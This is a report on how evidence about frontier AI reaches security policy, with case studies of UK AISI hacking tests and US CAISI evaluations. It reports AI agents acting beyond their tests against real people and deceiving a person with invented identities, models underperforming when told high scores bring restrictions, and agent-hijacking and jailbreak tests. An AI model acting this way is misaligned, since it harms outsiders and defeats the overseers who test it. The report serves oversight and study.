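# How technical evidence about advanced AI reaches decisions on global security

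## From a technical finding to a security decision

Governments have to judge whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) makes the world safer or more dangerous. This mostly means judging *frontier models*, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Private companies build them, largely for civilian work such as writing software, analysing documents and answering scientific questions. The companies, and the testers and academics who study the models, therefore have most of the information a government needs about them, and someone has to pass it on to the minister, general or legislator who decides.

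The question has no single answer, partly because AI can cause harm in different ways. In *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025) distinguish misuse, where someone uses a civilian system for a purpose its makers would reject, from accidents, where the intended use does unintended harm. They add structural effects, where the spread of AI changes societies or the rivalry between states without anyone having planned it. Researchers can learn a good deal about misuse by testing a model, and something about accidents, but almost nothing about whether two governments will start racing each other. Experts also disagree about how likely and how severe these scenarios are, so a government that consults them will get several answers.

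### What AI could do for security, and to it

The *offence-defence balance* is the question of whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more. The idea comes from military studies, where it refers to how much each side must invest to win, according to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025). In hacking, a model that finds software flaws can help either side. It strengthens security when the software's owner runs it first and repairs the flaws, and weakens security when an intruder runs it first. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe found in 2019 that a little more investment tends to favour the attacker when both sides invest little, and the defender when both already invest a lot. This result assumes that the defender spends money on security, which is a safe assumption for a cloud provider but not for a small hospital. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites Rebecca Slayton, a scholar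 of science and technology studies, for the related point that the balance depends on what it costs an organisation to build and manage its skills, and that these costs differ between organisations. A claim that AI favours the attacker is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which attacker and which defender.

*Crisis stability* is the degree to which rivals in a crisis lack an incentive to strike first or escalate. It is part of strategic stability, which Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, associate with rivals who deter one another and have no rational reason to escalate to nuclear use. AI could improve stability by sorting radar and satellite data faster, giving leaders more time to discover that an alarm is false. But using the same image analysis to find an opponent's mobile missile launchers would give that opponent a reason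 to fire before losing them. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* warns that AI-assisted hacking is also a danger, because leaders who doubt the integrity of their own nuclear command systems "might lash out". Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, adds the risks of accidents, miscalculation by machines, and AI-enabled warfare so fast that a conflict can escalate before humans have the chance to pause.

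*Proliferation of weapons knowledge* means the spread of know-how for making biological, chemical or other weapons to people who lacked it. A model that explains and troubleshoots laboratory procedures can speed up work on medicines and diagnostics, and so strengthen a country's defenses against an outbreak of any origin. It can also help someone who wants to cause an outbreak. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment for governments, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote that AI systems can lower the expertise barrier by combining scattered information and tailoring advice. They added that it remains hard to assess how far material obstacles still hold such people back.

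*Loss of control* refers to scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people could regain it only at extreme cost, or never. Software can monitor AI agents, which act on a computer with little supervision, at a volume no human team could read, and a government that runs such monitoring well is safer for it. The danger is that an agent with access to cloud computing or a power grid evades its monitors. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for a severe case: the system has the necessary capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. Each condition needs its own kind of evidence. A laboratory can test for capabilities, but the facts about deployment are scattered among thousands of customers. Some experts consider loss of control "implausible", while others think it could lead to human extinction.

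### Six steps

Getting from a laboratory result to a government decision involves six steps: gaining access to the model, taking measurements, interpreting them, reporting the findings to an official, choosing among options, and following up. Different people do the work at each step, and a failure at any of them can leave a sound result with no effect.

Developers have access to a model from the start, while everyone else has only the access that the developer allows or a law compels. *Pre-deployment access* is an outside tester's access to a model before its release, often with some safeguards removed so that the tester can see what the model would do if someone defeated them. Independent evaluators seek it from companies, as do government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Commerce Department's testing centre (CAISI, renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026). Mingyan Liu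 explains in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that, under US Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, the government asks participating developers for their most capable models in the cyber domain up to 30 days before selected "trusted partners" receive them. A month is a short time for testing, and the tester sees only what the developer supplies. According to Bengio and colleagues, leading companies run internal systems more capable than anything the public can use.

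Evaluators in companies, government institutes, independent firms and universities can test a model once they have access to it. An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be prevented from doing. These can differ, since a model may be able to write malicious code and still refuse nearly every request for it. Security officials often most want to know about *uplift*, which is how much better people perform a task with an AI model than with the other means they have. Evaluators can measure uplift most directly by giving some people the model and others only the internet, then comparing the results. Such studies are slow, and awkward to run when the task is dangerous, so evaluators often use question sets instead.

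One example is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful applications. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, developed it with CAISSI and published it in October 2026. The best of about 30 frontier models Scale tested got roughly 67% right, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale's research lead said the aim was to find out how much the models could help a novice. But the 67% measures only the models' answers, so estimating what a novice could do with them requires assumptions about the novice.

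Tests can overstate or understate a model's abilities. If a model's training data included the test questions, its score will be too high. A model that recognises a test may behave differently, and in experiments some models scored lower than usual after researchers told them that a high score would bring restrictions. Evaluators may also fail to bring out a model's full abilities. Bengio and colleagues mention reports that outsiders added supporting software to some models and obtained greater hacking ability than tests before release had shown.

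The developer is usually the first to interpret the score, in a *system card*, the document that reports a model's test results and safeguards at release. The company chooses which tests to include and how to describe them. Many developers also set *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which they have said extra safeguards or checks apply, and governments can set them too. Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold takes judgement, because the answer can depend on which test is used. In 2025 one AI system finished in the top 3% of a high-school-level hacking contest but solved nothing in a professional one. An official could have heard about only one of these results.

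It therefore matters who interprets the evidence. Under the US order, the director of the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, both sets the classified standard and makes the final decision on which models meet it. Liu objects that this leaves no outside party with the expertise to catch an error. Intelligence agencies do have knowledge that model testers lack about who might attack and how. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, forecast with 95–100% confidence that by 2027 AI would make cyber offence more effective and efficient, while also offering an opportunity for defensive tools. The forecast leaves open whether attackers or defenders will gain more, and the first update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), which relays it, calls the future balance unclear.

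Few officials read technical papers. Think tanks, scientific panels, civil servants and intelligence briefers shorten the findings for them, and qualifications get lost. The same update describes a contest for automated security tools held by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. One AI system found 77% of the synthetic flaws in the contest software and patched 61%. In the body of the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues likewise wrote that the 77% referred to flaws "introduced by the competition organisers" (the system also found some unplanned ones). But the executive summary presented the 77% as a share of the vulnerabilities "present in real software", in a paragraph on cyberattacks that left out the patching figure. The slip is small, and the paragraph goes on to say that the balance between attack and defence is uncertain. Still, someone who read only the summary would think the contest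 produced a stronger result about offence than it did.

A finding can also reach negotiators whose remit doesn't cover it. Boulanin and colleagues report that the diplomats who negotiated the UN's Global Digital Compact largely left out the weaponisation of civilian AI because military uses lay outside their mandate. The long-running talks on autonomous weapons have covered only AI that armed forces develop.

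An official can restrict access to a model, ask for a delay, order more tests, spend money on defence, or do nothing. Evidence narrows these options but seldom picks one, since a test can't determine how much risk a society should accept. The choice also depends heavily on prior beliefs about AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, by Andrew Reddie, Oliver Stephenson and Yong-Bee Lim, illustrates this with AI-assisted hacking. People could read the same evaluation and still disagree about what to do. Someone who thinks AI is mostly hype will find the concern overrated. Someone who regards it as a normal technology may expect defensive tools to spread over a couple of decades and contain the problem. Someone who expects superhuman systems soon may want a revolution in regulation. The chosen measure can also undermine its own purpose, since a safeguard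 that stops a model from answering hacking questions denies those answers to defenders too.

Follow-up means finding out whether anyone carried out the decision and whether it worked. Auditors, legislators and testing institutes can all do this, but often nobody does. An audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, shows how long even a well-run process takes. In spring 2026, GAO got round the safeguards of four widely used AI platforms and obtained information that could help someone carry out an attack. It dated its report 16 October and released it publicly on 18 November, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested the audit, then promised an early hearing on AI risks in the next Congress, which convenes in January 2027. GAO agreed with one of the companies,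 Anthropic, that the tests captured a point in time and involved too few trials for statistical significance. The tests can still show that the safeguards were beatable, but not how often they fail or whether they would fail today.

### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers often have to decide about a new technology before there is strong scientific evidence on its benefits or risks. Bengio and colleagues call this the *evidence dilemma*. If policymakers act early, their rules may be ineffective, unnecessary or even harmful. If they wait for conclusive evidence, serious harm may occur before adequate safeguards exist. Describing the dilemma does not settle which error is worse, and people disagree about how much evidence a legislature should demand before it acts.

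Many technologies pose this problem, but it is sharper with frontier AI because the systems keep changing while they are being studied, so waiting may not add much useful knowledge. According to Bengio and colleagues, the programming tasks that AI agents could reliably complete grew during 2025 from ones that take a human under ten minutes to ones that take about half an hour. Major legislation typically takes years. The report by Bengio and colleagues, published in February 2026, covers evidence from before December 2025, so an official who opened it the following autumn was reading about models nearly a year old.

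Rules can become outdated in the same way. Some governments impose duties on developers whose models were trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since made models much more capable by letting them compute for longer while answering, which doesn't change the amount used in training. A threshold that tracked capability reasonably well when officials drafted it may therefore track it poorly by the time it takes effect.

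Secrecy makes waiting even less useful, because outsiders cannot check a secret test for mistakes and other governments cannot learn from it. The threshold under the US order is classified. The government released 132 pages after the advocacy group Protect Democracy requested records and sued, but the commentator Gary Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the framework had been revealed only "very partly". There are good reasons to keep some details secret. A Scale executive told FedScoop that the company wanted to keep DualChem's data away from models because they "overfit" to widely distributed tests. GAO withheld the prompts that got past the safeguards, presumably so that nobody could reuse them.

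Developers also hold most of the data. They know what went into training, what went wrong during development and how the model did on internal tests, and they keep much of this private. Outsiders can hardly reproduce the work, because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. In the reference list of the 2026 report, an asterisk marks works that were published by an AI company or whose authors are mostly affiliated with industry. Bengio and colleagues write that AI developers increasingly report attackers, some of them linked to states, using their models in cyber operations, and all five works cited for this carry the asterisk. The reports can still be true, and companies can see user accounts that academics can't, but a government that uses these reports depends on the companies' willingness to look for such attacks and disclose them. The Federation of American Scientists'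 *Converging Risks* (2026) accordingly treats government capacity to evaluate claims about AI, without depending entirely on private assurances, as the foundation for all its other proposals.

*Converging Risks* also asks anyone who proposes to wait whether the evidence is likely to arrive in time to change course, and whether anyone can speed it up. Reddie and colleagues, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, suggest that governments track a small set of indicators, such as how long AI systems can work unaided, and tie them to decision points in advance. This seems the most promising way to ease the dilemma, because officials can commit to a response before knowing whether they will need it. However, it works only if someone outside the company can observe changes in the indicators.

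### Did the evidence matter?

To judge whether evidence affected a decision, one has to establish who knew what, when they knew it, and what they then decided. The hardest part is establishing whether they would probably have decided differently without the evidence.

A finding can precede a decision without causing it. An official may have already chosen the policy and welcomed a study that supported it. A scandal, an election or a rival's move may have led to both the study and the decision. Senator Hassan asked for the GAO audit before there were any results, so the results cannot have caused her concern about AI and attacks. They may have led to an earlier hearing, or given her better arguments for one she would have wanted anyway.

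If a decision copies a specific number or condition from a test, the test probably influenced it. The test had little influence if a draft written beforehand reads the same as the final text. Researchers can also compare officials who saw a result with others who faced the same choice without seeing it. Advance commitments provide the clearest evidence. In 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards after testing could not rule out that the models might help novices develop biological weapons. Where a company had already published a rule linking such a result to such safeguards, there is a fairly good case that the result led the company to add them, though it might have done so anyway to protect its reputation or because a competitor had.

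It can also be a mistake to assume that a finding with no visible result had no influence. It may have persuaded an official to leave a sensible policy alone, or a developer to fix a fault quietly before release. Outsiders would find little evidence of either.

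## The UK AI Security Institute and its tests of AI hacking ability

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government laboratory that tests frontier models. During 2026 it measured how well successive models could break into simulated company networks. Its results reached the prime minister, the AI minister and the agency that advises British organisations on cyber defence. In this case the government could produce much of its own evidence, but only because American companies chose to give it their models.

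### A research body inside a ministry

AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced it in November 2023 at a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The department's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave it the tasks of evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic safety research and passing information between companies, governments and the public. Under the same paper, AISI is not a regulator, does not determine regulation, does not declare any system "safe" and is not responsible for decisions about release.

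Its published reports therefore mostly describe what a model did and how far to trust the result, and leave policy to others. They include some basic advice to organisations, such as installing security updates. For more detailed advice, AISI refers readers to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the arm of GCHQ that helps the country defend its networks. The NCSC advises businesses on how to respond to the growth in AI hacking ability that AISI measures.

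AISI had about 100 employees in May 2026, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, reprinted from the New York Times. Staff other than senior leaders could earn up to £145,000, and many had given up far larger pay packages at AI companies. The government had backed the institute with £360 million. Its annual budget is about eight times the roughly $10 million its American counterpart gets, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press story.

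The institute has close links with the people who use its findings. Adam Beaumont, its interim director in the spring of 2026, had been a senior AI official at GCHQ, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advised the then prime minister, Keir Starmer. These links mean that results can reach decision-makers directly, but AISI shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies, so outsiders can't tell whether ministers hear something different from what the public reads.

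Companies voluntarily agree to give AISI access to their models before deployment. In return, AISI's red team, which attacks a model's safeguards as a hostile user would, tells the developer how it got through so that the developer can fix the weakness. The team has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI had studied more than 30 systems by the end of 2025. Developers do not tell AISI how they trained these systems.

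Other governments have set up similar bodies, and ten members formed an international network in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. China has an institute but was not among them. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations*, in December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety", and made the UK its coordinator. The members compare testing methods. AISI has a separate agreement, from May 2026, to share research findings with Australia's institute.

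### A simulated attack in 32 steps

On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but kept it from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks worldwide. AISI was the only government body outside the US to receive the model for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement.

AISI began with capture-the-flag exercises, puzzles in which the model must find a weakness in a system and retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could complete the expert-level puzzles before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. But each puzzle tests a particular skill in isolation, while a real intruder has to chain dozens of steps across many machines.

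AISI built *cyber ranges*, simulated networks for practising attacks. The range called "The Last Ones" imitates a small company's network and divides an attack on it into 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimated that the whole attack would take human experts 20 hours. The testers gave the model access to the network, instructed it to attack and let it work alone. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes.

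Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and was the first model to complete it. On average it got through 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed on another range, "Cooling Tower", which imitates an industrial site. AISI warned against reading much into this failure, because the model got stuck in the ordinary IT parts of the range and the result is therefore weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

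In May AISI tested a newer *checkpoint*, or saved version, of Mythos Preview. The checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports these scores and adds that a later version of the same model can change test results as much as a new release can. Officials who ask whether a government has tested a model should therefore also ask which version it tested.

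In the same post, AISI estimates the trend. It defines the length of each task in a set of smaller exercises as the time a human expert would need, then works out the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. AISI did not know whether they marked a new, faster trend, and its data were hardly enough to tell. The set had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and both models solved nearly all of them. Most of the task lengths were also experts' estimates, since AISI had timed people on little more than a third of the tasks.

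### What ten runs can show

Ten attempts are few, and a simple calculation shows how much they leave uncertain. Assume that a model has the same chance $p$ of completing the range on every attempt, and that the attempts don't influence one another. A 95% confidence interval then gives the values of $p$ that fit the result reasonably well. For 3 successes in 10, the lower end is the value at which 3 or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time:

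$$\sum_{k=3}^{10}\binom{10}{k}p^k(1-p)^{10-k}=0.025$$

The solution, about 0.07, is the lower end of the range. The upper end is about 0.65, the success rate at which 3 or fewer successes would occur 2.5% of the time. So the April result is consistent with a model that succeeds anywhere from about once in fifteen attempts to about two in three. For 6 successes in 10, the same method gives a range of 26% to 88%.

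The intervals overlap a great deal. If the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview were equally good and succeeded in nine of their twenty attempts combined, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time. The counts on The Last Ones therefore don't establish that the newer checkpoint was better. Its success on Cooling Tower, where the older one had failed, is stronger evidence that it was. GPT-5.5 and the April checkpoint had identical scores, but one could still be several times as reliable as the other.

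Even one success shows an official that the model can complete the attack, and three make it unlikely that the result was a fluke. A low success rate may be enough for an intruder who can keep trying. A model that succeeds 7% of the time has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and at a 30% success rate the chance is 97%.

This reasoning only works if the intruder can fail without consequence. That was true on The Last Ones, because the range had no active defenders or defensive software, and AISI did not penalise the model for actions that would have set off alarms. In a network with a competent security team, the team might notice the first clumsy attempt and shut the intruder out. The model also started with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to obtain. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended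 systems once inside, but it could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. More runs would have narrowed the interval but would not have helped answer this question.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports that some sceptics thought people were making too much of Mythos, since GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking tests and its launch had caused no catastrophe. This is a good reason not to treat scores on such tests as forecasts of damage. It is weaker evidence that this hacking ability is harmless, because criminals need time to adopt a new tool and defenders had begun using the same models to find flaws.

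### Actions nobody had asked for

In early August 2026 AISI reported that, during routine hacking tests with access to the live internet, some AI agents had acted against real people and organisations that were not part of the tests. AISI had discovered this by accident. The agents ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities to deceive a person into approving harmful code. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told The Indian Express that the actions had failed, that AISI had stopped them quickly and that the public had no access to the versions AISI had tested.

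The August finding concerned what models tend to do without being told to attack, whereas the Mythos Preview tests had measured what a model can do when given that instruction. The finding also showed that a government test can endanger outsiders. Shortly before, OpenAI had disclosed that its own agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. Responding to these incidents in an NCSC statement, the agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called for strong safeguards and real-time oversight from the outset, because detecting an incident afterwards would not be enough.

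In October AISI examined why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did by returning the model to the point before the attack and changing the information it had. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the researchers repeatedly told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the rate of attacks did not fall. This suggests that clear instructions may not prevent such incidents. In some runs the model stated that an attack would be harmful and then carried it out. AISI found signs of motivated reasoning, in which a model favours conclusions that let it continue, and found them more often in Mythos 5 than in less capable Anthropic models. Anthropic replied that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour at once, but agreed that the underlying failures were not specific to hacking.

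### The dispute over access

In September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The US government had begun its own pre-release testing under Executive Order 14409. Politico cited two unnamed sources, a senior American official and another person familiar with the matter, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*.

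AISI has confirmed restricted access to only one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. In a letter published that month, AISI wrote that Anthropic had made clear when it released the model that no organisation outside the US had access to it. The passage that newspapers quoted gives no reason for the restriction. Press reports in October did not name any OpenAI model that AISI had been refused. Infosecurity Magazine stated that the Trump administration had blocked access by testing bodies outside the US, but The Indian Express noted that British ministers had not confirmed a wider loss of access.

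Narayan announced on 12 October that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, "including Gemini 4 Argon". He attributed this to weeks of talks with the US government and the developers, some of them at a gathering that King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland. Newspapers reported that Britain had regained access. But Gemini 4 Argon comes from Google, which was not one of the companies in Politico's report. Narayan did not list the other models, so his announcement alone could not show that OpenAI and Anthropic were again giving AISI access to their newest models.

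Better evidence came in December, when AISI published tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. According to TRT Haber's Turkish-language report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI said that AISI had tested a pre-release version of the model. So at least OpenAI was sharing models before release by late 2026. It is less clear whether Anthropic was, because the December tests covered only OpenAI's models, and AISI wrote only that it expected to test models from other laboratories in future.

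The episode showed how little the UK could have done if it had been refused access. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes AISI as highly effective but points out that it has no legal power to make a company share a model. Coordinating the international network did not help either, although the US is a member. When reporters asked how long the access would last, Narayan said that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

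Dependence on the companies' goodwill might also tempt a tester to go easy on them. AISI's published work shows little sign of this, since the August and October reports can't have been welcome at Anthropic or OpenAI. The greater danger for ministers is that they stop getting information about the newest models, which are the ones they most need to know about.

### Warnings, pilots and a bill

The first official response to the Mythos tests was to warn businesses. In its April report, AISI urged organisations to invest in security and directed them to the NCSC's scheme for basic protection. In May, according to an article reposted by longform.social, Narayan said that AISI's testing showed AI hacking ability "advancing much faster than we expected" and that this was starting to create real risks for organisations with weak defences. In November the NCSC went further and told the country to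 prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years. The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* reported that the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, blamed organisations that had been "doing tech on the cheap" for decades. He thought AI had made old weaknesses much easier to find and exploit on a large scale, rather than creating new ways to attack.

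In his 12 October speech at Imperial College London, Narayan said that he and two other ministers would lead an urgent effort to use frontier models to find weaknesses in government systems before attackers did. AISI, the NCSC and a government department would work out how to contain incidents involving AI agents. The government would also consider changing the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before the House of Lords, to deal with serious AI incidents and near misses. He told developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control the risks.

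The speech also contained the government's best evidence that AI helps defenders. In two pilots, frontier models had helped officials find and address more than a thousand vulnerabilities in government systems. A central monitoring service had helped cut the time to repair known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. Infosecurity Magazine also mentions internal hackathons in which officials used frontier models to find over 400 flaws, which they then patched. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how the institute used frontier models to search its own research platform for configuration errors.

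These figures are encouraging, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. A count of vulnerabilities doesn't show how many were dangerous, or how many an ordinary scanning tool would have found. To learn what the models added, the government would have to compare them with such a tool on the same systems. Narayan credited the faster repairs to the monitoring service and did not say how much of the improvement came from AI. The shorter repair time still matters whatever caused it, because a hacker who finds a known weakness now has about one week to use it instead of seven.

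In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of AI, objected that the plans were not binding. She said protections would be "considered" and near-miss reporting "looked at", but there was no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. Even a duty to report incidents might apply only to the operators of essential services, who would be the victims, and not to the companies whose models had caused the harm.

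In response to the speech, the security firm Palo Alto Networks warned against heavy-handed regulation, and Neal Swaelens of Manifold Security argued that a reporting duty would achieve little unless companies monitored their agents, because they can't report what they haven't noticed. He gave the example of an OpenAI agent that entered an Australian government health website without permission, in a breach that took months to come to light.

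Polo's objection still applied at the end of November. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the bill would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and would extend to data centres and companies that manage IT for others. The only amendment it mentions committed the government to reviewing whether its own services should come under the rules. None of this would require a developer to report an incident or give AISI a model.

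The government was quicker to spend money. On 24 October it announced a further £120 million for AISI as part of the coming Budget. AISI's findings may have helped secure the funding, but the timing suggests other causes too. Two days earlier, governments and companies around the world had shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, as The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports.

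### A letter and a harder network

At the end of November, AISI's directors wrote to Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, to warn him about the growing risks. Their four-page letter, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, became public on 30 November at his request, so there is a public record of AISI's findings reaching the prime minister. The letter was mainly about AI companies using AI to build their next models. It stated that current safety techniques "have significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for much more capable systems.

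Burnham read its conclusion to a committee of MPs the same day, including the statement that the institute's experts "remain highly uncertain" (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). Such qualifications tend to be dropped before evidence reaches a prime minister. His own view, that the world was at a tipping point, was firmer than the experts'. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and said that Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an international agreement on keeping humans in control.

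It is hard to say how much of this the letter caused, because Burnham had several reasons to act. A cyberattack had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline the week before, and he said the attackers had used AI tools. He had also just spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The letter probably shaped how he made the case.

He had also seen the results of a new hacking test, which AISI published the next day in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network with much stronger protection than The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately leave a route through it. Engadget reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed.

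Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra took over the target systems in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in all 11 runs that it finished, and an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The method used above for the Mythos tests gives 95% intervals for the success rate of 74% to 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 72% to 100% for GPT-6 Astra, so there is little doubt that both models were reliable on this range. The attacks were also cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, and its fastest took the five hours reported in headlines.

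Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) sets out the many limitations that AISI listed. The testers had disabled the models' safeguards. They had also switched off some Windows protections, which did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. They had mistakenly given the models more initial access to internal systems than intended. Most importantly, Zero Energy had automatic security software but no people or AI responding to an attack. After April, AISI had planned to test models against active monitoring and real-time response, but it still had not done so on Zero Energy, which left the most important question from the Mythos tests unanswered. However, AISI also believes that the models' real abilities exceed what it measured.

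The NCSC had to turn these results into advice. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, wrote that the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, or provide evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British business networks without human help. The range results alone could not support this judgement, which Haigh based on the security practices that the NCSC commonly encounters. Many real networks may be less secure than Zero Energy.

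AISI had estimated that *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, trail the leading models in hacking ability by several months. Haigh used this estimate, put the lag at four to six months, and concluded that abilities like Astra's would probably be available in open models during 2027. A company's safeguards offer much less protection once people can run the model themselves. He advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

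The rest of his advice was to take systems off the internet if they don't need to be there, protect administrators' accounts and keep tested backups. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Haigh acknowledged none of it was new but said the urgency was. AISI's tests had little effect on what the NCSC recommended, but they gave it a reason to demand faster action. The NCSC now wanted organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours, while the government was taking eight days to fix its own, according to Narayan's figures in October.

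## The United States: from published model tests to classified ones

The US Commerce Department has tested AI models since the Biden administration, and its testing centre used to publish some of the results. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order about frontier models that are unusually good at hacking. It directed the National Security Agency (NSA) to identify these models using a classified test. The Commerce Department's centre stopped publishing assessments of models at about the same time. American officials may now have better evidence, but it has become much harder for anyone else to check.

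### A testing centre in the Commerce Department

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards. CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to turn the institute into CAISI, which would be the industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI (NIST, 2025).

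CAISI depended on voluntary agreements with developers. It later renegotiated the August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI* reports. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supplied versions with weakened safeguards or none, and the agreements allowed for testing in classified settings. Specialists from other agencies could join the tests, and they gave CAISI feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security. Their agencies could therefore learn about results that CAISI did not publish.

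CAISI's testing was never fully open. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. But in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration explicitly instructed CAISI to publish its evaluations of Chinese models.

That September, it published the first result of those instructions, an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some public and others built by CAISI with universities and other agencies. In software engineering and hacking, the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

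The security tests showed a wider gap. In one, CAISI gave AI agents malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow them as agents built on American frontier models. The DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details in the simulation. When CAISI used a common *jailbreak*, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

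A company choosing a model for its own software could use these results directly. But Lutnick also used them to claim a victory over China. He called the report an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that American AI "dominates". The South China Morning Post's *Tech war* (2025) repeated the word "adversary".

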